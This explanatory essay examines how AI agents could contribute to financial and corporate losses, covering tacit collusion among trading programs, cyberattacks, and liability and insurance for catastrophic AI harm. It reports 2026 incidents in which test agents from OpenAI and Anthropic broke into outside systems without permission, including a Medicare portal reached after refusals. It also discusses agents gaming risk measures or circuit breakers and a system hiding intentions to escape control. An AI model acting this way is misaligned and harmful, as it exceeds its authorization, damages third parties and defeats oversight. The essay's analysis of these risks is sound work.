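According to a column in Mint, Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators identify the kinds of AI that traders use and add safeguards that respond to the speed and scale of agents. A fund can remove the advantage of leaving first, for any kind of investor, by charging departing investors the cost of the hurried sales. They then receive 80 cents instead of $1, and the remaining shares keep their full value.

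### When everyone sells at once

Investors who have borrowed heavily can be forced to sell even if they would prefer to wait. Suppose a group of funds owns $100 billion of the same bonds, paid for with $10 billion of their own capital and $90 billion of loans. Their lenders let them hold assets worth at most ten times their capital. If bond prices fall by 1 percent, the bonds are worth $99 billion and the funds have $9 billion of capital left. They may now hold only $90 billion of bonds, so they must sell $9 billion.

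Those sales lower the price again. If selling $10 billion of bonds reduces the price by 0.5 percent, the forced sales reduce it by another 0.45 percent, which forces more sales. The total fall is about 1 / (1 − 0.45) = 1.8 times the original, by the same formula as for agents that copy each other. If fewer buyers are available and selling $10 billion reduces the price by 1 percent, the multiplier is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A 1 percent fall then becomes a 10 percent fall, enough to wipe out the funds' capital.

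AI agents could make such a spiral worse by leading more funds to buy and sell the same bonds, or by driving away potential buyers. According to EconoTimes, Barr worries that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in the same way. A shared flaw or manipulated information could then disrupt a whole market.

The best-known case of automated selling is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9 percent below the previous day's close, mostly within minutes, then quickly recovered much of the loss. According to the US market regulators' joint report, an investment company had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program was designed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

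High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though there were few new buyers. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused futures trading for five seconds, and soon afterwards the price stabilized and began to recover. The causes remained in dispute, and in 2015 American prosecutors accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash with large orders that he intended to cancel.

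The program in 2010 followed a crude rule that worked badly when other programs reacted to it. A more capable agent might notice that the price no longer made sense and stop selling, or start buying. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, agents with accurate information brought prices closer to the asset's true value. But an agent that recognizes a bargain can't buy it without capital, and agents working for the funds in the example would still have to stay within the lenders' limit.

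The flash crash also did not turn into a financial crisis, because prices recovered within minutes, too quickly for the losses to spread through the banking system. Share prices took longer to recover after the fall of October 19, 1987. According to Mint, later investigations found that computers programmed to sell when prices fell had turned a correction into a crash. Exchanges then introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price movement.

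### Can trading programs collude without an agreement?

Suppose two trading programs have better information about a share than other investors. If both trade cautiously, the price reveals their information slowly and each earns $10 per round. If both trade aggressively, competition reduces their profits to $6 each. If only one trades aggressively, it earns $14 and the other earns $3.

In a single round, trading aggressively is always more profitable. In repeated trading, each program can punish the other by trading aggressively forever after the other has done so once. Let d be the value of a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. Caution is worthwhile if

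10 / (1 − d) ≥ 14 + 6d / (1 − d)

which holds when d is at least 0.5. If a round lasts one second, d is almost 1 for any normal trader. The programs therefore need no agreement to keep their profits high, as long as each can detect when the other stops cooperating.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested this possibility by replacing the informed traders in a market model with programs that use reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent. Two mechanisms produced this result: punishment, and a shared learning error in which bad early results led the programs to avoid aggressive trading even when it would have been profitable.

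The Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that collusion could also help traders manipulate prices. In a pump-and-dump scheme, traders push up a price and then sell to later buyers. This is cheap in a market with little trading, where even small orders move the price. If many trading programs take part without communicating, none is large enough to stand out as the manipulator.

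Brunnermeier is unsure whether AI traders coordinate more easily than people. Similar models would make coordination easier, but human players of the board game Go became more varied and creative after learning from AI. He also points to Anand and colleagues' finding that Q-learning programs coordinate better than language models. Programs that are good at colluding may therefore also be the most likely to join a financial run together.

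To make collusion harder, he suggests executing orders in batches at random intervals and publishing less detailed data. These measures would hide which trader stopped colluding and delay punishment. They would do less against a shared learning error, because such an error doesn't depend on punishment.

He also considers making traders liable for collusive outcomes, because neither messages nor intent would be available as proof. A court would then have to distinguish collusion from sensible reactions to the same news, which can look alike in trading data.

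Collusion would usually be a steady cost to other investors rather than a rare disaster. It would matter more for crises if programs used it to build up large positions that later collapsed together.

### One cyberattack on many banks

Banks and funds buy important services from a few technology companies. At a central bankers' conference in Sintra, Portugal, Isabel Schnabel of the ECB's executive board warned that an attack on one large cloud company could disable many financial institutions at once, according to a report in Mint. A bank that can't send payments leaves other banks short of money they expected that day. Customers can't easily tell whether a frozen bank has a technical problem or is insolvent, so a run may begin as soon as its systems work again.

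AI models can find flaws in software that companies then need to repair. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in Sintra that releasing a repair creates a race, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw it fixes.

Suppose 200 banks use the same software, and each day a tenth of those still unprotected install the repair. If attackers need 30 days to work out the flaw, about eight banks will still be unprotected by then. If AI cuts this to two days, 162 will be. But if AI also enables half of the unprotected banks to install the repair each day, only 50 will be unprotected after two days. AI's effect on this risk depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more, and Breeden noted that not all companies have access to the newest models.

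The head of the International Monetary Fund, Kristalina Georgieva, warned in June 2026 that AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos model "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web (2026). Her warning did not include an estimate of how likely such an attack is. The ECB has told banks in the eurozone to strengthen their defences against attackers who use AI.

Agents might also attack without being told to. Brunnermeier cites OpenAI's report that in July 2026, models in a cybersecurity test broke out onto the open internet and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks, so the incident is evidence of what agents can do but not of how often ordinary agents would do it.

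### Markets that people cannot read

In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium in August 2026, Brunnermeier considers what would happen if AI agents could predict people much better than people could predict the agents, which he calls asymmetric understanding. In ordinary markets, a seller may know more about a company than a buyer does, but both understand what a profit or a default is. Under asymmetric understanding, people could not translate an agent's reasons for trading into concepts they know.

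His main example comes from the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, and only later recognized its value. To create such an asymmetry, an agent must understand the other side as well as be hard to explain, so two AI traders that can't predict each other don't create one.

Under asymmetric understanding, people would learn less from prices. If investors know that a share price equals 100 plus twice the strength of some hidden news, they can infer from a price of 104 that the news has a strength of 2. If the agents' reaction could be anything between one and four times the strength of the news, the same price could imply a strength anywhere from 1 to 4. People who can't tell why a price has fallen are reluctant to buy, and in the bond example a shortage of buyers raised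 the multiplier from 1.8 to 10.

This would also weaken the tools that authorities use in a crash. Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening. But capable agents could exploit them. If trading stops after a fall of 7 percent, for example, an agent might sell at 6 percent to get out before the pause, which would make the pause more likely. Agents could also trigger a pause to shut out rivals.

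A kill switch that turned off all AI trading could do more harm than the trading itself. Suppose a firm buys $1 billion of shares and plans to sell futures to protect itself if prices fall. If the authorities shut down its agent between the two trades, a 5 percent fall would cost the firm $50 million. Algorithms also do most of the trading that lets others buy and sell at short notice, and people could not quickly replace them. Brunnermeier argues that if society depended on the agents, no authority could really use the switch.

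He therefore proposes separate markets, one for fast trading dominated by AI and another for slow, simple orders. If the fast market failed, people could still trade in the slow one, which would also preserve their trading skills. A kill switch would become more credible because essential trading could move to the slow market.

Brunnermeier acknowledges that separation would make markets less efficient in normal times. It could also make a crash in the fast market deeper. In the bond example, if half of the buyers moved to the slow market and the indebted funds stayed in the fast one, selling $10 billion of bonds might lower prices by 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Regulators would also have to prevent people in the slow market from secretly using AI to choose their trades. Separation would be most useful if it stopped losses from spreading, which depends on whether the same banks lend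 to traders in both markets.

Requiring a person to approve large trades is no easy solution either. Agents that rarely need approval can do damage without it, and people stop checking trades if they have to approve them constantly. Brunnermeier adds that a person who can't understand a trade approves it blindly, so the requirement makes that person responsible for the trade without restoring human control over it.

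Agents could also exploit how regulators measure risk. Suppose an agent's task is to maximize profit while keeping the 99 percent value at risk low. It could collect $6 million by promising to pay $500 million if an event with a 0.9 percent chance occurs. The average profit is 6 − 0.009 × 500 = $1.5 million. The payout is rare enough to leave value at risk unchanged, but it brings the 99 percent expected shortfall to about $444 million. Brunnermeier notes that an agent can find such strategies without intending to deceive anyone.

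Central banks might face a similar problem when they lend to prevent a crisis. Agents could learn from past rescues which positions make a rescue unavoidable, and the central bank might recognize the trap only afterwards. Brunnermeier recommends simple, strict rules that leave agents less to exploit. If a central bank wants to keep traders uncertain, it should choose at random within announced limits, because agents could probably work out any hidden rule. He admits that simple, strict rules would restrict good risks along with bad ones.

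His paper is openly speculative. He gives no probability for the scenario it describes and thinks AI's advantages in finance "likely outweigh the downside risks". AI can make financial advice cheaper, detect fraud and help supervisors examine far more data. The simulations so far don't show agents with the superior understanding he describes, and the language models in *Ex Machina* struggled to predict even each other.

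One of his proposals would be useful even if that future never arrives. He wants central banks to test what would happen if a widely used AI model failed or suddenly became unavailable, and whether banks could switch to another. Having a substitute mattered during the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, when card payments failed and people could pay only in cash.

### How worried are central banks?

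About 87 percent of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Their concerns included cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing profits at AI companies, so the figure doesn't show how many fear runs or crashes caused by agents.

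The ECB's stability review of the same month describes eurozone banks as "well positioned" to absorb shocks because of their strong profits, capital and ample liquidity. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB considers safeguards less developed in parts of the non-bank sector, which includes investment funds. The fund runs and forced sales in the examples above would start in that sector, so strong banks are only partly reassuring.

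Central bankers differ in emphasis when they discuss AI, and the statements cited here contain no probabilities. According to The Next Web, ECB president Christine Lagarde wants countries to coordinate their response to the risks from AI. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh told the audience in Sintra that he expected greater prosperity and could not play the "doomer". Breeden argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that central banks must keep the next technological surprise from becoming a test of financial stability.

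### A crash that needs no agents

AI could also contribute to a financial crisis if investors lost confidence in AI companies' profits. According to Barr, the seven largest AI companies will probably have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of 2026, and Infobae reports that their other commitments, such as data-centre leases, exceed $3 trillion. Suppliers and chip makers have also invested more than $100 billion in AI laboratories and cloud companies, which use the money to buy chips from their investors. If customers' spending doesn't replace this money, both the investors and the companies they fund could lose sales. Barr compares the pace of borrowing with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, but he is less worried about direct losses because the debt behind the AI boom is still limited. According to Mint, the Bank for International Settlements,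 which serves central banks, warned that a reversal of the AI boom could push some economies into recession. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500, most of them technology firms benefiting from the boom, make up about 40 percent of the index, so if their shares fell, even investors who never chose to bet on AI would lose money.

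## How large could losses from AI agents in companies become?

When a company lets an AI agent pay invoices, set prices or update software, the agent can do these things wrongly. As in the section on simultaneous failures, a catastrophe here means the ruin of one company or heavy losses at many.

A simple formula gives the loss from a single fault:

loss = harmful actions per hour × hours until someone stops them × loss per harmful action

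Suppose an agent pays 60 invoices an hour, worth $5,000 each on average. A fault makes it send one payment in ten to the wrong account, so it makes six wrong payments an hour. If someone stops it after eight hours, the company has misdirected 6 × 8 × $5,000 = $240,000. A clerk who made the same mistake but paid only six invoices an hour would have misdirected $24,000 in the same time.

Limits on the agent's authority can cap the loss. If a person must approve further payments once the agent has sent $500,000 to accounts it has never paid before, a fault that sends money to such accounts can't cost more than $500,000, however long it lasts. The loss also depends on how much the company can recover. If banks return three-quarters of the misdirected money, the $240,000 loss falls to $60,000. Money is harder to recover after a month than after a day, so slow discovery both lets more money go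 out and reduces the share that comes back.

Finally, other companies may use the same agent. If 1,000 of them do and the fault reaches them all, they lose $240 million together.

### Slow discovery and the tail

If every fault has the same chance of discovery in each hour and lasts eight hours on average, the distribution of fault durations has a thin tail. The chance that a fault lasts more than 80 hours is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

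In practice, some faults are obvious and others are subtle. If the hourly chance of discovery varies between faults (here according to a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative), the chance that a fault lasts longer than t hours can take this form:

P(T > t) = (8 / (8 + t))^2

The average delay is still eight hours, but the chance of a delay longer than 80 hours rises to 1 in 121. The chance of one longer than 800 hours is about 1 in 10,000, and after 800 hours the invoice agent would have misdirected $24 million, a hundred times the average loss. For long delays, the formula approximates a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2. Uncertainty about how visible the next fault will be makes the tail fatter, much as uncertainty about the variance does in Weitzman's theorem.

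The $500,000 limit works well against such a tail because it removes every loss above that amount, although it lowers the average loss by only about a third, to $162,000.

### What earlier software failures cost

On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2013). In the formula, that is 5.3 million orders an hour, for three-quarters of an hour, at about $115 an order. If the losses built up at a steady rate, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

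No single order was large enough to look dangerous. The SEC found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it, and none linking the account that received the trades to the firm's overall exposure. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Finextra adds that investors rescued the firm, which later merged with a competitor, Getco.

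NotPetya, in June 2017, was a deliberate attack, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military. The malicious program entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread around the world. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk put its loss at up to $300 million, about 1 percent of its revenue that year. That was comparable to Knight's loss, but Maersk did not come close to ruin because it was a much larger company.

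On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, or an average of about $44 million for each company affected. Fast discovery helped less than it would have at Knight, because each computer crashed immediately and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

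These failures are well known because they were so expensive, so we can't use them to estimate how often such losses occur. But they show that ordinary software can cause losses of hundreds of millions of dollars at one company and about ten billion across a large group of companies.

### The incidents of 2026

During an OpenAI test, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, 2026, and reached dozens of servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, counts more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion earlier that week. The agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

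OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eight days after the break-in began, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face a day later. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in before OpenAI, which was running the agents. OpenAI could have known sooner, because one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. The people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. As at Knight, warnings could shorten the incident only if someone understood them.

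Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs. It also accepted slower research in return for stricter controls, as OpenAI (2026) had announced in July. Neither company has published a figure for any monetary loss. The agents gained nothing from the break-in, since most of them already had answers that the test would have accepted.

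The incident led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30, reports that the company's models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 systems within about an hour.

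The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them on July 24. The two organizations it had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It has given no figure for the damage.

On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It read public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct the delays that followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on September 10. The agency's security team saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned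 of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". The political consequences were larger, as the government set up a taskforce and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. The government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). None of these accounts gives a monetary loss.

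| Event | Time until the company responsible stopped or discovered it | Published loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | more than $460 million |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | $5.4 billion for large American companies |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 8 days | none |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | three to four months for the earliest | none |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | up to 54 days | none |

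The expensive failures ended within minutes or hours, while the less noticeable ones lasted for days or months. This is somewhat reassuring, because people quickly notice when money disappears or computers crash. But the invoice agent's $30,000 an hour can go unnoticed in a large company's accounts, and it adds up to more than $20 million over a month.

### What agents change

Companies already faced risks from speed, shared software and careless updates, so agents don't add them. Knight's program sent about 1,500 orders a second, while the recorded events at Hugging Face averaged a few a minute. Shared software or careless updates caused most of the damage in 2017 and 2024.

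AI agents do add the ability to exceed their authority. Knight's program could do great harm, but only by sending orders. The agents of 2026 entered systems they had no permission to use, and the Medicare agent did so after the portal had refused its requests. A company can't work out its largest possible loss from a list of an agent's permissions if the agent can acquire new ones. For example, the $500,000 limit on the invoice agent protects the company only if the agent can't get around it.

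Agents can also reduce losses. A capable agent might have detected that Knight's orders had already been filled, which Knight's program could not do. In Anthropic's tests, the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real, whereas the oldest continued. Anthropic warns that three isolated cases don't establish a trend.

AI also helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion and analyse it in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests. It had to use a model on its own computers instead.

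These incidents are weak evidence about ordinary companies. All the models ran without some or all of the safeguards on public products, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed led to unauthorized access, or about 1 in 23,500, and four of those involved the same organization. Agents that process a company's invoices would probably break into systems at a much lower rate, because they haven't been asked to hack anything.

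### What would a $100 billion loss take?

If half of the 500 largest American companies each lost as much as Knight did, the total would be 250 × $460 million = $115 billion. That is more than ten times the estimated loss from NotPetya, but far smaller than the falls in consumption that drive the growth models' results.

A shared fault could plausibly reach that many companies. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers supply the underlying models for more than 80 percent of deployments. It is harder to imagine every company losing as much as Knight did, because each would need to have given its agents control over hundreds of millions of dollars, with no working limit and no quick way to reverse the agents' actions. The total could also exceed the direct losses if the companies stopped paying suppliers or lenders.

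Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. They contrast the refund policies that AI invented in 2022 with the lawsuits over deaths in 2025. But the worst incident should become more severe as companies use AI more, even if each task is as safe as before. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 2, quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubles the largest loss. Company spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, so growing use could explain at least part of the trend.

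### The cost of checking

Limits and checks can prevent many of these losses, but companies may not want to pay for them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of having agents do a task is falling exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

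Suppose a reviewer checks one in 50 of the invoice agent's payments at random and recognizes every wrong one. She finds the first after 8.3 hours on average, when the agent has misdirected $250,000. If the agent becomes ten times faster and the reviewer doesn't, she still takes 8.3 hours to find the first wrong payment, but the loss is $2.5 million. To keep the loss at $250,000, the company would have to check ten times as many payments.

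Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink as well. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, which agents now take over. Experts who turn their knowledge into data also help train their own replacements. Using one AI to check another creates false confidence if both miss the same errors.

They argue that companies will then choose to deploy agents they haven't verified, because the companies keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. They call the hidden harm a "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction).

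For example, suppose an agent saves a company $20 per task. One unchecked task in 10,000 causes $100,000 of harm, or an average of $10 per task. A check costs $5 and catches every harmful task. The table shows the average gain per task.

| Choice | Gain to the company | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Check every task | $15 | $15 |
| Don't check, and the company bears all the harm | $10 | $10 |
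| Don't check, and the company bears a fifth of the harm | $18 | $10 |

If the company bears all the harm, it checks. If it bears only a fifth, it earns $3 more per task by not checking, and society loses $5. In general, a company that cares only about its average profit will check if

share of the harm it bears × expected harm per task > cost of a check

In the example, it has to bear more than half of the harm.

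The most worrying tasks are those that agents do cheaply but people can't afford to check, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". Suppose an agent gains a company $20 per task before checks and harm, the expected harm is $30, and a check that prevents it costs $25. Society loses $5 per task with checks and $10 without them, so it would be better off without the agent. But a company that bears only a fifth of the harm gains $14 per task ($20 − $6) without checks, so it will use the agent unchecked.

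### Reasons for a company to be careful

The argument is weakest for losses inside the company. An agent that deletes a firm's records or misdirects its money hurts the firm first. Knight bore its own trading loss, and traders on the other side of its orders gained much of that money, so society probably lost less than Knight did. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors. Catalini and colleagues observe that companies first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can check the result in seconds. Careful buyers would behave this way, although competition may later push companies towards riskier uses.

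Checking can also take far less work than reading every result. A program that compared Knight's 4 million outgoing orders with its 212 customer orders would have detected the problem almost immediately. Such controls can catch faults that show up in numbers the company already records, but not work that scores well on every measure and still fails to do what the company wanted, which is what Catalini and colleagues worry about most.

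Business customers can write audits, limits and compensation into their contracts, or switch suppliers, but this may put only mild pressure on suppliers. After its update crashed millions of computers, CrowdStrike reported that it retained about 97 percent of its subscription revenue in the following quarter. Customers had built their security around its product, and replacing it would have been expensive. Contracts also do little for outsiders, such as the organizations whose systems Anthropic's models entered during a test that those organizations had no part in.

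A company's concern for its reputation protects strangers only if someone finds out that the company harmed them. Two of those three organizations learned of the intrusion because Anthropic told them. That Anthropic looked for incidents and published them suggests that some companies think honesty is worth the harm it may do them. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach about a month after recording it, which suggests that companies feel less pressure to be prompt than to be honest.

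Self-interest also can't protect a company from a danger it hasn't noticed. Knight had every reason to prevent its loss, yet the SEC found that the company had mostly confirmed that its existing controls worked instead of asking how its software might fail. Trout and colleagues report that only one in five businesses surveyed has a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Many of the businesses that have slowed down may therefore still not know what their agents could do.

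A company also cannot lose more than its capital. A firm with $500 million in capital would bear all of a $100 million loss but at most 5 percent of a $10 billion loss. By the rule above, it has the least reason to pay for checks against the largest losses, unless someone else makes it pay in advance.

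## Can liability and insurance cover catastrophic AI losses?

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm to others, gives a company a reason to be careful. If its AI agents have a 1 percent chance of costing strangers $100 million, its expected liability is $1 million, so it gains from any precaution that removes the risk for less. In this section, a catastrophe is a loss larger than the responsible company can pay, up to and including economic collapse and human extinction.

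Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 0.1 percent chance this year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. The company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only 0.1 percent of $10 billion, or $10 million. It would turn down a $20 million precaution that removed the whole risk, even though the benefit to society would be fifty times the cost. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because victims who win in court can't collect most of what they are owed.

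Compulsory insurance helps a little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), by Cristian Trout, uses damages of about $20 billion to test whether AI developers are judgment-proof, because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that sum. If the company in the example had to buy $20 billion of cover, its premium would have to include at least $20 million (0.001 × $20 billion) for expected claims. Adding the risk to its own assets would bring its expected cost to $30 million, still only 3 percent of society's expected loss.

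The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that negligence gives better incentives when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns of the table add each program's cost to the expected harm or payment.

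| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected total for society | Expected total for the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2 percent | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $0.4 billion | $205 million |

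The comprehensive program is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Under a negligence rule, if courts treat the advanced program as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it pays $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster, so it chooses the advanced program over the basic one.

Ramakrishnan expects a negligence rule to encourage the comprehensive program too, but with his figures the incentive is too weak, so the rule would only reduce the problem. If courts required that program, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and accepting liability, because $60 million is less than $200 million.

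### Making companies pay for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of AI's expected harm lies in disasters for which nobody could pay compensation. He therefore wants courts to make defendants pay before such a disaster happens, through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss.

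Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a near miss in which an AI system reveals its bad intentions while the harm is still small, so its developer can reprogram it or shut it down. A more cunning system might have waited until it could escape human control. Compensation for the small harm does not account for the much larger risk the developer took by deploying the system.

In the trillion-dollar example, suppose a near miss has a 10 percent chance this year. To make the company account for the full $1 billion that society expects to lose, a court would have to award $1 billion / 0.1 = $10 billion after a near miss, which is everything the company owns. If the chance were only 1 percent, the award would have to be $100 billion. The company could pay at most $10 billion of that, so its expected payment would fall to $100 million.

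The proposal thus works only if near misses are common enough for the company to afford the damages. Weil similarly accepts that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. An AI system that behaved perfectly until it seized control would never produce a case for the courts.

Companies might also learn to prevent near misses rather than disasters. If the company in the example cut the chance of a near miss from 10 to 1 percent without making its system any safer, it would save $900 million in expected damages. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger. He proposes basing damages on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is the right principle, but a jury would have to estimate how one accident relates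 to an event that has never happened.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), another of Trout's papers, adds legal objections. No court has used punitive damages this way, the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, and the change would affect all of tort law (the law of compensation for harm). The paper also argues that such noisy awards are unlikely to make companies more careful.

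Very large penalties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that tests its product and records the dangers gives plaintiffs evidence that it knew about them, which exposes it to punitive damages. In 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and notified the organizations whose systems its models had entered. A company that could face a $10 billion award for a near miss might choose not to do such a search.

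Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about how far courts can go without new rules. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil favours strict liability because a plaintiff claiming negligence must identify a precaution the developer omitted, and for some dangerous behaviour no known precaution exists. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the decision to release a system negligent in itself. In the lawsuits he examined, no developer had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. But a suit over one person's injury is weak evidence of how courts would handle a disaster with millions of victims.

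In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan thinks society urgently needs rules that apply before any harm occurs, with outside experts checking that developers investigate their risks. Ramakrishnan's case is stronger for the largest losses, since a regulator can act before a near miss and regardless of what the company can pay.

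### What an insurer needs

Weil's plan also includes compulsory insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurance makes a company pay premiums before any harm occurs, which liability fails to do for a judgment-proof company. But an insurer can offer cover only if it can estimate the risk, spread it over many customers and stay solvent after a year of heavy losses.

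Estimating the risk of AI agents from past claims is difficult because the agents change so quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months. They want insurers to rely on tests of each system, including deliberate attempts to make it fail. Insurers have estimated risk with little data before. Early nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, while a government report of the time put it at 1 in 20,000. A later study found the insurers' estimate roughly right. But reactors changed much more slowly than AI models do.

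Insurers must also be able to tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million and the other half have a 3 percent chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $20,000. The safer customers, whose expected loss is only $10,000, may then leave, which would raise the premium for those who remain to at least $30,000.

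The hardest requirement for AI agents to meet is that losses must not occur together. Suppose an insurer sells cover to 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Assume that investors want a return of 10 percent a year on that capital because they might lose it. The table compares the case where losses are independent with the case where a shared fault hits all the companies at once.

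| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per company | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Insurer's total loss in a 1-in-200 year | about $127 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | about $27 million | $9.9 billion |
| Annual return that investors require | $2.7 million | $990 million |
| Premium per company, before expenses | about $10,300 | $109,000 |

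The expected loss is the same, but the shared fault makes the premium more than ten times as high. Few companies would pay $109,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. Adding customers doesn't help, because each one adds $1 million to the loss from the shared fault.

Like value at risk, the 1-in-200 rule leaves out losses that are less likely than its cutoff. If the chance of the shared fault were 0.4 percent instead of 1 percent, the insurer would have no losses even in the 1-in-200 year, and the rule would require no extra capital. The insurer could charge $4,000 per company, collect $40 million, and go bankrupt if the fault occurred and led to $10 billion in claims.

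### Are AI agents becoming easier to insure?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is the most detailed attempt to answer this question, and it comes from people who would profit from a larger market for AI insurance. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is the only author who endorses every claim in it. His 36 co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the insurance broker Aon, as well as academics such as Weil.

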